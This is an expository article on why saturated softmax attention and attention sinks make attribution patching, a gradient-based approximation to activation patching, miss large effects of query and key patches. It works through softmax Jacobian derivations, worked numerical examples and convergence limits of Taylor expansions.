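# Saturated softmax attention and attention sinks as limits on gradient-based attribution

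## Attention, patching and the linear estimate

An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one position in a text to another. At each position the head computes a vector called a query, which helps determine the positions it draws on. To find out whether that query matters for the model's answer, a researcher can compute a gradient, the rate at which the answer changes as the query changes. But a query can matter even when its gradient is correctly computed and almost zero. In some heads with such a gradient, replacing the query with the one the same head computes on a different text changes the answer.

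### How an attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers, each made of several heads, alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately through units called neurons. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to study one head alone.

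Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The rest follows the recipe of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

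The attention score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores at position $i$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. (Some papers call these weights "attention scores".) The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The sums stop at $j = i$ because a language model applies a causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions.

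Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head reads from is separate from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values determine the content. A query can therefore affect the answer only through the attention weights at its own position. If changing the query leaves those weights the same, the change has no effect downstream.

Dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to help keep the softmax from saturating. *Attention Is All You Need* suggests that large dot products push the softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients". The textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if the entries of queries and keys have roughly unit variance, their dot product has a variance of about $d_k$. For a head with 64-dimensional keys, a typical dot product would then have a magnitude of around 8 before the division and around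 1 after it. This keeps scores moderate at the start of training, but a trained head can still produce large ones because the division doesn't limit how much training can enlarge $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

If four tokens have attention scores of 8, 1, 0 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.998, 0.0009, 0.0003 and 0.0009. This pattern, with nearly all the weight on one token, is called near-hard attention. The softmax is then saturated, meaning the weights are so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores barely affect them.

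The token with all the weight is often the first one. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention that its content does not warrant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) credits the observation to Xiao and colleagues (2023) and reports that the first token typically receives far more weight than any other token. In many models, the first token is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which marks the start of the text and has no content of its own. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with BOS always in first place relies on BOS for its sink, while a model trained without BOS forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

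Sinks and saturation can occur together or separately. A head with 60% of its weight on BOS has a sink, but its attention weights still respond to small changes in its scores. A head that puts almost all its weight on a name in the middle of a sentence can be fully saturated without having a sink.

### Activation patching

The direct way to learn whether a component matters is to change it and look at the output. Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, does this by replacing the component's activation with one from a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as a standard technique for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour.

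One prompt pair comes from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of fast approximations to patching. The clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, names the city Barcelona and leaves the country blank, and the model should continue with "Spain". The noise prompt has the same form but names Beijing. The researcher runs the model on the noise prompt and stores its activations, the intermediate vectors of the computation. Then comes a run on the clean prompt in which the stored noise activation overwrites the clean one at a single component $n$, while everything after that component recomputes as usual. The effect of the component is the resulting change in a metric $L$:

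$$I(n) = L(\text{clean run with } n \text{ set to } n_{\text{noise}}) - L(\text{clean run})$$

Kramár and colleagues define $L$ as the negative log probability of the clean answer. Others prefer the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers, where logits are the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities.

When the component is a query, the keys and values stay as they were on the clean prompt. The head scores the clean keys against the Beijing query, applies the softmax to the new scores and outputs the resulting weighted average of the clean values. If the new scores favour another token, the head's output can change completely.

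A measured effect always depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt identifies components that handle the language, and may leave factual recall unchanged. So a query that has no effect under one noise prompt may have a large effect under another.

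Kramár and colleagues begin all their single prompt pairs with BOS. Under the causal mask, later tokens cannot affect the key and value at BOS, so these are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. A head that puts almost all its weight on BOS can respond appreciably to the change of prompt only if a changed query, or a changed key at a later position, draws weight away from BOS. The queries and keys are therefore the components worth testing in such heads.

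Patching can be done in two directions. Placing noise activations in the clean run, as above, tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising places clean activations in the noise run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one of them has no effect because the other still produces it, whereas denoising either one has an effect. Even an exact patch therefore measures a component's importance in only one sense, but it is still the quantity that faster estimates approximate and the fair standard for judging them.

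Patching takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda worked out a shortcut at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022 and later published it as the write-up of an unfinished project. Attribution patching (AtP), as Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it, treats the model as if it were linear around one of the two runs. In the noising form that Kramár and colleagues use, the estimate is

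$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

that is, the noise activation minus the clean activation, times the gradient at the clean activation. Activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product: multiply entry by entry and add up.

Attribution patching gets all the activations from two forward passes, one per prompt, and all the gradients from one backward pass on the clean prompt. One backward pass is enough because backpropagation computes the derivative of a single number with respect to every intermediate activation. Each component then needs only a subtraction and a dot product. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads and the prompt has 100 tokens, so patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward one,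 so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes, which is less by a factor of about 30,000.

The underlying approximation predates its name, and Kramár and colleagues also trace it to work by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). It has since become routine in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list automated circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing among its uses, but consider its reliability poorly understood.

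Nanda's original version runs in the denoising direction and takes its gradient on the noise prompt. The choice of prompt matters for near-hard attention because the gradient describes only the run in which it is computed. If a head is saturated on the clean prompt but not on the noise prompt, the noising estimate for its query can be close to zero even when the denoising estimate is not.

### What linearisation assumes

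Let $a$ be the activation in the starting run and $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it, and write $M(a)$ for the metric as a function of that activation. The exact effect is the slope in the direction of the patch, added up over the whole way from the old activation to the new one:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \, dt$$

"Linearisation" here means that attribution patching replaces every slope along this path with the slope at the start, where $t = 0$. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant along the path, or if it happens to average to its starting value.

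Zhang and Wang write the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the starting activation, a measure of how fast the slope changes there. Halve the patch and the estimate halves, while the leading error term falls to a quarter. For a small enough patch with a nonzero slope the estimate is therefore good. But nobody chooses $\delta$ to be small. The two prompts determine it, and it is whatever distance separates the Barcelona query from the Beijing query.

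*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a one-variable example in which a linear estimate is far smaller than the actual effect. Its numbers fit the curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens. The function changes by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Its slope at $x = 1$ is about 0.034, so a linear estimate made there puts the effect of going back to 0 at 0.034, too low by a factor of nearly 30. The slope is still correct, and it predicts small changes well. Shifting $x$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the function by 0.00033, compared with a prediction of 0.00034.

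The same holds for the query in the opening puzzle. A near-zero gradient can correctly show that a small shift in the query barely moves the metric, but be wrong as an estimate of the effect of replacing the query with the noise query, which is what activation patching measures. The gradient with respect to the query can be near zero because the head is saturated or because the head's output doesn't affect the answer whichever token it attends to. It looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect a hidden effect.

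Nanda predicted much of this when he listed where he expected the method to do badly, though he cautioned that these were "wild speculations" with limited empirical backing. The list includes circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) that depend on a few attention weights starting very close to zero or one. He wrote that if an important activation goes from a saturated to an unsaturated region, the linear estimate shows no change while the exact patch shows a large one. He expected gradual shifts, such as a weight going from 0.3 to 0.7, to cause little trouble. He also expected the method to fail for "big" activations, such as the entire residual stream at a position, because patching them is not a small change to the model.

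He also cared about the direction of the error. A false positive is a component that the estimate ranks as important but that has little measured effect, and a false negative is one with a large measured effect that the estimate ranks as unimportant. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, sorting the components by the size of the estimate and then patching them exactly, starting from the top. This exposes every false positive they reach, but false negatives are too far down the list to be checked. Finding them for certain would require patching every component, which the method was supposed to avoid. Saturation in the starting run produces false negatives. Nanda reasoned that when a head becomes saturated only after the patch, the estimate is too high, and exact patching exposes the error.

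He tested the estimates on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The estimates tracked the exact effects well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. However, Kramár and colleagues found pronounced false negatives in the much larger Pythia-12B, especially among queries and keys.

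These results need not conflict. If no decisive head starts out saturated on a given pair of prompts, saturation won't make the estimate miss an important effect. The estimate can also agree well over most components but have large errors on a few. In a small test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

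## Why the gradient of a nearly one-hot pattern is close to zero

A change in a query affects the metric through the attention scores, then the attention weights, then the head's output. The scores are linear in the query and the output is linear in the weights, so of these steps only the softmax, which turns scores into weights, can saturate.

### From the softmax to the score gradient

Take a single query position and drop its index, so that token $j$ has score $s_j$ and attention weight $p_j$ (the $a_{ij}$ of the earlier formula). Each weight is $p_i = e^{s_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. Raising $s_j$ has two effects. It raises $Z$, which lowers every weight in proportion, and it raises the numerator of $p_j$ and of no other weight. The quotient rule combines them:

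$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The matrix of all these derivatives is the softmax Jacobian. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is $p_j(1-p_j)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and falls to zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. The derivative with respect to another token's score is $-p_i p_j$.

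The remaining stage runs from the weights to the metric $L$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the head's output. The weight gradient of token $j$ is then

$$c_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = g \cdot W_O v_j$$

This is the token's contribution to the metric: the rate at which the metric would rise if the head copied more from token $j$ while the other weights stayed fixed. The chain rule joins the two stages and gives the score gradient:

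$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i c_i\, p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j) = p_j\,(c_j - \bar c), \qquad \bar c = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for the training loss. They treat it as a comparison between a token's contribution and the weighted mean $\bar c$ of what the head already copies, so the token's score has a gradient only to the extent that the two differ. The mean is easy to compute because it equals the dot product of the output gradient with the head's output, as *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) notes in its proof of the formula.

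The formula shows why a weight gradient can be large while the score gradient is close to zero. The contribution $c_j$ does not include any attention weight, so it can be large even for a token that gets almost no attention. The score gradient is $p_j$ times the difference between $c_j$ and the mean, so it is close to zero when $p_j$ is.

### Every score gradient is of order ε

Suppose one token has weight $1-\varepsilon$, the others share the remaining $\varepsilon$, and the largest and smallest contributions differ by $R$. Each of the other tokens has $p_j \le \varepsilon$ and a contribution within $R$ of the mean $\bar c$, so its score gradient is at most $\varepsilon R$ in size. The dominant token has a large weight, but it makes up nearly all of the mean, so its contribution is close to $\bar c$. The difference is $\sum_k p_k (c_{\text{top}} - c_k)$ over the other tokens, which is at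 most $\varepsilon R$ in size, so the same bound holds for the dominant token's score gradient.

When a softmax pattern is nearly one-hot, the gradient is close to zero even for the dominant token. A weight of 0.98 has a slope of only $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$ with respect to its own score. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) wrongly describes saturation as a state in which gradients vanish for every position except the maximum.

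In an invented example, a head attends to three tokens, BOS, A and B. The weighted mean of their contributions is $0.98 \times 0 + 0.015 \times 2 + 0.005 \times (-1) = 0.025$.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight gradient (contribution) | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.98 | 0 | −0.0245 |
| A | 0.015 | 2 | 0.0296 |
| B | 0.005 | −1 | −0.0051 |

The metric would rise at a rate of 2 if the head copied more from A, but it rises at a rate of only 0.03 as A's score increases. The lower rate is accurate for small changes in the score. Raising A's score by 0.1 with the contributions fixed increases the metric by 0.0031, close to the predicted 0.0030.

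*Echo* (2026) proves that the spectral norm of the whole Jacobian, the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the scores, is at most $2\varepsilon$. For the three-token head, the bound is 0.04 and the actual norm is about 0.033. When the pattern is exactly one-hot, the Jacobian is zero.

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the gaps between scores. If the top score among $n$ tokens exceeds every other by at least $\Delta$, $\varepsilon$ is at most $(n-1)e^{-\Delta}$. In the three-token head, BOS leads A by about 4.2 and B by about 5.3. Raising the BOS score by another 5 would cut $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to about 0.00014 and shrink the score gradients by a similar factor. How far training can widen these gaps depends on the constraints on the query and key matrices. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) compares two ways of parametrising these matrices when inputs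 are bounded. The norm of the Jacobian stays above a positive constant if the matrices' columns must remain orthonormal, but it can become arbitrarily small if their singular values can grow. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism for unstable training, not a complete proof.

The score gradients in the table sum to zero, as they do in any attention row, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights, and therefore the metric, unchanged. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) checked this in a model of size 100M and found a median residual of about $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Two deliberately altered backward passes left residuals of about 0.25. Checking the sum takes little compute and helps test whether code computes the true score gradient, but it can't show how well that gradient predicts the effect of a patch.

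### Three causes of a small score gradient

Saturation is only one way to get a small score gradient. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite the formula as a sum over pairs of tokens. With the contributions written out, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_{k \ne j} p_j\, p_k \; g \cdot (W_O v_j - W_O v_k)$$

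Each term is the product of two attention weights, a difference between two values, and the sensitivity of the rest of the network to the head's output. A term is small if any of these factors is small.

If one token has nearly all the weight, every pair of tokens includes at least one with almost none, so every product $p_j p_k$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even if the values differ widely and the metric is highly sensitive to the head's output. The three-token head is saturated in this way.

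Score gradients can be zero even between tokens where the softmax is not saturated, if those tokens contribute equally. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. If the metric equals the head's output, the mean contribution is 1 and all three score gradients are zero. Raising the first score moves weight away from the second token at a rate of 0.25, the fastest the softmax allows, but both tokens have the value 1, so the output does not change. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report that it occurs in the models they tested.

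The example depends on the third token having no weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the score gradients would be 0.08, 0.08 and −0.16. Edin and colleagues therefore prove only a bound. If all tokens with weight above some threshold have equal contributions, their score gradients are at most proportional to that threshold. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) has a lemma for the related case in which a group of tokens leads the rest by a gap $\Delta$. The weights' sensitivity to scores outside the group falls off as $e^{-\Delta}$, regardless of how weight is distributed within the group. A head can therefore be nearly insensitive to scores outside the group while weight still shifts easily between tokens inside it.

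If every value in the row is identical, the score gradients are exactly zero for any attention pattern, even a uniform one. *Mean Mode Screaming* (Lu, 2026) uses this to explain a training failure in a 400-layer diffusion transformer, an image-generating model. In a representative run, the gradients for queries and keys fell by about four orders of magnitude, while those for the output matrix $W_O$ stayed above zero. The token representations in deep layers became nearly parallel, which fits the explanation. A sudden gradient spike and other changes occurred at the same time, so the run is weaker evidence than the lemma.

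**An unresponsive downstream network.** If $g$ is close to zero, every contribution is also close to zero, whatever the attention pattern. This may be accurate, because the rest of the model may not depend on what the head writes. But $g$ is itself a local slope and can be misleading, for instance when a later head is saturated. It can also be small because effects along several routes cancel, which Kramár and colleagues treat as a failure separate from saturation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. A linear estimate that overstates the indirect part by a tenth gives 0.01.

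We can't distinguish these causes using the score gradient alone, but we often can using the attention weights and weight gradients, which come from the same forward and backward pass. In the saturated three-token head, the contributions are 0, 2 and −1, so attending to different tokens would have different effects. In the example with equal values, both attended tokens have a contribution of 1. In an unresponsive network, all the contributions are near zero.

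The remedies also differ. When the weights are saturated, recomputing the softmax with the replacement query can reveal weight moving to another token. When the contributions are equal, deleting one of the two scores changes nothing, because the other token takes over its weight. An exact patch of that single score also has no effect, so researchers have to change both scores to see the pair's combined effect. A replacement query may do this, since it changes all the scores. When $g$ is small, any problem lies in later layers, and repairing the gradient of this softmax won't help.

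### The value path stays open

A token influences an attention head through the value it supplies and through its effect on where the head attends. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) separates the derivative of an attention layer into a value path and a weight path to match, and splits the weight path into query and key parts. Saturation affects the value and weight paths very differently.

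On the value path the derivative never passes through the softmax. For one query position,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = p_j\, W_O^{\top} g$$

so the gradient reaching a value vector is its attention weight times the output gradient, carried back through $W_O$. In the three-token head, BOS's value receives 98% of that gradient, A's 1.5% and B's 0.5%. As the pattern approaches one-hot, the value path through the attended token approaches full strength.

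The query's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j p_j\,(c_j - \bar c)\, k_j$$

Because the score gradients sum to zero, subtracting the weighted mean key $\bar k$ from every $k_j$ leaves the sum unchanged. The sum is therefore a covariance between contributions and keys, with the attention weights as probabilities. When one token has almost all the probability, this covariance is close to zero, however different the other tokens are. Long keys can partly offset this, since the *Echo* bound on the query path is proportional to both the size of the key matrix and $\varepsilon$. But lengthening all the keys also widens the gaps between scores, and $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with the gap.

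The attribution patching estimate for a query inherits the problem directly. Replacing the query changes each score by some amount $\Delta s_j$, and since scores are linear in the query, the estimate is

$$\hat I(q) = \sum_j \Delta s_j\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}$$

Every term contains a score gradient of order $\varepsilon$, even though the score changes themselves are exact.

The first position in a text is the extreme case because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore exactly 1 and its query gradient exactly 0, as Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) show in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. Here zero is also the correct estimate for a patch of any size, because there is no other token to attend to.

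Keys need some care because one key takes part in the scores of many queries. The gradient reaching a key is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{tj}}\, q_t$$

where $t$ runs over all positions that can attend to token $j$. If the head is saturated at each of them, each term is small, but a long text has many terms and they may add up. The value of a popular token accumulates gradient in the same way, with large terms in place of small ones.

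Chen and colleagues measured this accumulation in models they trained from scratch and in four pretrained ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. At the normalised input to each attention layer, the median training-loss gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. In their 1B model, the excess came mostly from the value path and to a lesser extent from the keys, while the query gradients varied comparatively little across positions. These results are averaged over layers, saturated or not, so they don't measure how much saturation reduces the gradient through any single head's query path. They do show that a sink can have an unusually large gradient overall, even though the score gradients in a saturated row are small.

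When the head attends to BOS, the large gradient at BOS's value vector does not help attribution patching, because that vector is the same in both runs and the estimate multiplies the gradient by zero. A's value vector can differ between the prompts, but its gradient is scaled by A's attention weight of 0.015. The query can also differ, but its gradient is small because the softmax is saturated. Attribution patching can therefore give small estimates for every input to a head that would switch from BOS to A under the noise query.

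### Earlier components lose gradient too

Backpropagation carries the small gradient to earlier layers. Suppose an early MLP layer writes a feature at the last position of the prompt, and a later head uses it in its query to find the name of a city. The gradient that reaches the MLP through this query is $W_Q^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial q$. If the head is saturated on the clean prompt, this gradient is of order $\varepsilon$, so the MLP looks unimportant even though replacing its output might change where the head attends. The same is true of an earlier component that affects the head through a key.

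The gradient is even smaller when a feature acts through several saturated heads in a row. If the feature acts through the query of one head, and that head's output acts through the query of another, the gradient picks up a factor of order $\varepsilon$ at each. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ at both, the product is 0.0004. *Echo* has a theorem of this form that multiplies the saturation bounds of successive attention layers. The theorem leaves out residual connections to isolate the effect of the softmax, so it doesn't imply that gradients in a whole transformer shrink this fast with depth.

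Because of the residual connections, an earlier component can affect the metric through many paths besides the queries and keys of saturated heads. It can act directly through the residual stream, or through later MLPs, unsaturated heads and the values of saturated heads. Its total gradient is the sum over all these paths, and only the part through the saturated queries and keys is close to zero. The error therefore varies between components. A component that acts through several paths gets an estimate that still reflects the others, but one that mainly affects where a saturated head attends can fall almost to the bottom of the ranking.

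Normalisation shrinks some gradients further. Many recent models apply RMSNorm, which rescales each residual-stream vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Chen and colleagues prove that RMSNorm multiplies the size of the gradient by at most a factor inversely proportional to the vector's size before rescaling. They find the strongest shrinkage at the first token, where those vectors are unusually large. A component that adds to the residual stream at that token can therefore have a small gradient even without a saturated softmax.

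### Saturation before transformers

Flat regions were a known problem long before attention. The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ has slope $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the same expression as a softmax weight's response to its own score, and with two tokens the softmax is exactly a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The tanh function, with slope $1-\tanh^2(x)$, also flattens at both ends. LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate transformers, use sigmoid gates to control how much content they store. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built some by hand with gates saturated at $\sigma(50)$, where the slope is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. In the network that counts letters, the content entered by a separate route, so gradient times input still gave sensible attributions, much as an attended value keeps its gradient in a saturated head. However, each of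 the five methods he tried produced wrong heatmaps for at least one of his networks. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input because saturated units have small gradients at the end of the path. The underlying requirement, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as the sensitivity axiom, is that any feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero attribution. In transformers, saturation has also been studied as a training problem. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) traced vanishing gradients for the query and key matrices to attention weights close to 1, and *LASER* (2024) analyzed the two-token case and proposed attending over exponentiated values to keep the gradient from vanishing.

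## How a larger change in the scores redirects the head

A score gradient predicts the effect of a very small change in a score. A patch often changes scores by several units at once, so its effect depends on how the attention weights change over that whole range. The softmax formula gives those weights exactly.

### When one score rises

Suppose token A has weight $p$ and its score rises by $D$ while all other scores stay the same. A's exponential grows by a factor of $e^D$. The other exponentials, which made up a share $1-p$ of the sum, do not change. A's new weight is therefore

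$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{D}}{1 - p + p\,e^{D}}$$

The same result looks simpler in terms of odds, A's weight divided by the weight of all the other tokens together. The rise multiplies the odds by $e^D$, so it adds exactly $D$ to their logarithm:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + D$$

The new weight is a logistic function of $D$, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. It reaches one half at $D = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is larger when the starting weight $p$ is smaller.

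In the three-token head, A starts with a weight of 0.015, so it reaches the midpoint, a weight of 0.5, when its score rises by 4.18. A rise of 6 takes A's weight to 0.86 and leaves BOS with 0.14. If the contributions stay at 0, 2 and −1, the metric rises by 1.69, from 0.025 to 1.72. The linear estimate of this change is six times the score gradient of 0.0296, or 0.18.

| Rise in A's score | A's new weight | Actual change in the metric | Linear estimate |
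|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.173 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.454 | 0.880 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.860 | 1.694 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.978 | 1.932 | 0.237 |

The estimate is too low by 40% for a rise of 1 and by a factor of nearly ten for a rise of 6. The table shows only the error due to the softmax, because holding the contributions fixed assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly to the head's output. In a real model the response is generally nonlinear, which adds further error.

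The linear estimate's error grows quickly as the starting pattern gets sharper. The gradient shrinks exponentially with the top token's lead, but the score change needed to overcome that lead grows only in proportion to it. For example, raising the BOS score by 5 shrinks the gradient for A's score about 140-fold but moves the midpoint only from 4.18 to 9.18. Raising A's score by 11 would then bring its attention weight to 0.86 and change the metric by 1.72, compared with a linear estimate of 0.0023.

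Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the same logistic identity in a proof about patching. They use $\log(1/\alpha)$ to measure how far a token's small weight $\alpha$ is from a large weight, which is 4.20 for A. A's weight becomes 0.12 if its score rises by 2 less than this, and 0.88 if it rises by 2 more.

### When the patch replaces a query or a key

A new query changes every score in its row at once. The score of token $j$ changes by $\Delta s_j = (q_{\text{noise}} - q_{\text{clean}}) \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, and the new weights are

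$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\,e^{\Delta s_j}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{\Delta s_l}}$$

Only differences between the score changes matter. The odds of A against BOS are multiplied by $e^{\Delta s_A - \Delta s_{BOS}}$, so the head can switch tokens even if no single score moves very far. Suppose the noise query lowers the BOS score by 2, raises A's by 4 and leaves B's unchanged. A's weight rises to 0.86 and the metric rises by 1.68, almost the same as when A's score alone rises by 6. The linear estimate of the metric's rise is 0.17.

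Patching one key changes one score in each row that can attend to it. Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax then reduces to a sigmoid of that key's product with the query, so the logistic formula holds exactly within each row. The size of the change depends on the row's query, and each row starts from its own attention weight on that key, so the same patch can redirect the head at some positions and barely affect it at others.

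Tanyel and Ayvaz have some indirect evidence on whether a patch moves the scores far enough to redirect a head. In six models with between 124 million and 1 billion parameters, they patched the whole residual-stream vector at one position, then repeated the patch with all later attention weights frozen at their original values. Summed over about 18,000 combinations of layer and position, 90% of the effect remained after freezing. Most of the effect on their tasks, which were largely grammatical, therefore came from what later heads copied and not from changes in where they attended. The total could still hide a few heads whose redirection is decisive on a particular prompt. The experiment also patched whole vectors, so it doesn't test patches to the individual queries and keys that feed directly into a softmax.

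### Why more Taylor terms do not repair the estimate

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of a Taylor series. Adding the second term, which accounts for the curvature of the logistic function at the starting point, improves the estimate for small rises in A's score. For a rise of 1, the estimate goes from 0.030 to 0.044, compared with an actual change of 0.050. For a rise of 6, however, the two-term estimate is 0.70, less than half of the actual 1.69.

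With a third term the estimate is 1.67, which is close to the true change only by coincidence. The fourth term raises it to 2.94 and the fifth to 4.06, although the metric could rise by only 1.975 even if A took all the weight.

The cause lies in the denominator of the logistic formula, which is zero when $e^D = -(1-p)/p$. No real $D$ satisfies this, but complex values do, and the nearest ones are

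$$D = \log\frac{1-p}{p} \pm i\pi$$

A Taylor series converges only within the distance to the nearest such point, called a pole. For A, that distance is $\sqrt{4.18^2 + \pi^2}$, or about 5.2. A rise of 6 is outside this range, so the series diverges there, and adding more terms doesn't fix the approximation.

The three-token head isn't unusual in this respect. The distance to the pole is always larger than the distance to the midpoint, but only slightly larger when the starting weight is small. The formula implies that if a token starts with less than about 24% of the weight, any rise that takes it to 90% is outside the series' radius of convergence. Derivatives at the clean prompt therefore cannot capture a complete switch from a sink to another token, and methods that approximate such a switch have to evaluate the softmax or its gradient somewhere else.

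### A gradual transition that can look like a jump

The attention pattern shifts continuously as the scores change, rather than staying fixed until some threshold and then flipping. *SSA* (2025), which attributes failures in learning from examples in the prompt to the softmax, describes the distribution as concentrating on its maximum once the gap between scores "exceeds a threshold", which could suggest a sudden switch.

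A token's softmax weight rises continuously with its score, with no threshold. If only that score changes, the weight goes from 10% to 90% over a rise of $2\log 9$, or about 4.4, whatever the starting weight. A smaller starting weight only means that the score must rise further before this transition begins. In the three-token head, A's weight reaches 10% after its score rises by about 2.0, and 90% after a total rise of about 6.4.

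The lead in score that the top token needs to reach a given share of the attention weight, such as 90%, depends on the number of tokens as well as on the share. A lead of 2.2 is enough against one other token, but a lead of 9.1 is needed against 999 others that all have the same score.

The switch looks abrupt when a patch moves a score much further than 4.4 units, because the attention patterns before and after the patch are both nearly one-hot but on different tokens. Patching with queries between the clean and noise queries would show the weight moving gradually.

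The transition becomes a true step only in the limit of zero temperature. The temperature $\theta$ divides all the scores before the softmax, and the transition has width $4.4\,\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the top-scoring token takes all the weight, which is called hard attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that training large transformers with hard attention tends to work poorly. Setting the temperature to zero after training also has a drawback, because the head then puts all its weight on the wrong token whenever that token has the highest score.

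The word "saturated" has a different meaning in formal-language theory, which studies what kinds of strings a network can recognise. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, define saturated attention as a generalisation of hard attention. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that a single highest-scoring key takes all the weight, but if several keys tie for the highest score, the head averages over them. A head whose keys all have the same score is therefore "saturated" even though it attends uniformly to the whole text. It may be far from saturated in the sense that matters for gradients, since two tied tokens with half the weight each are at the steepest point of the logistic curve.

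### Estimates from the steep part of the curve

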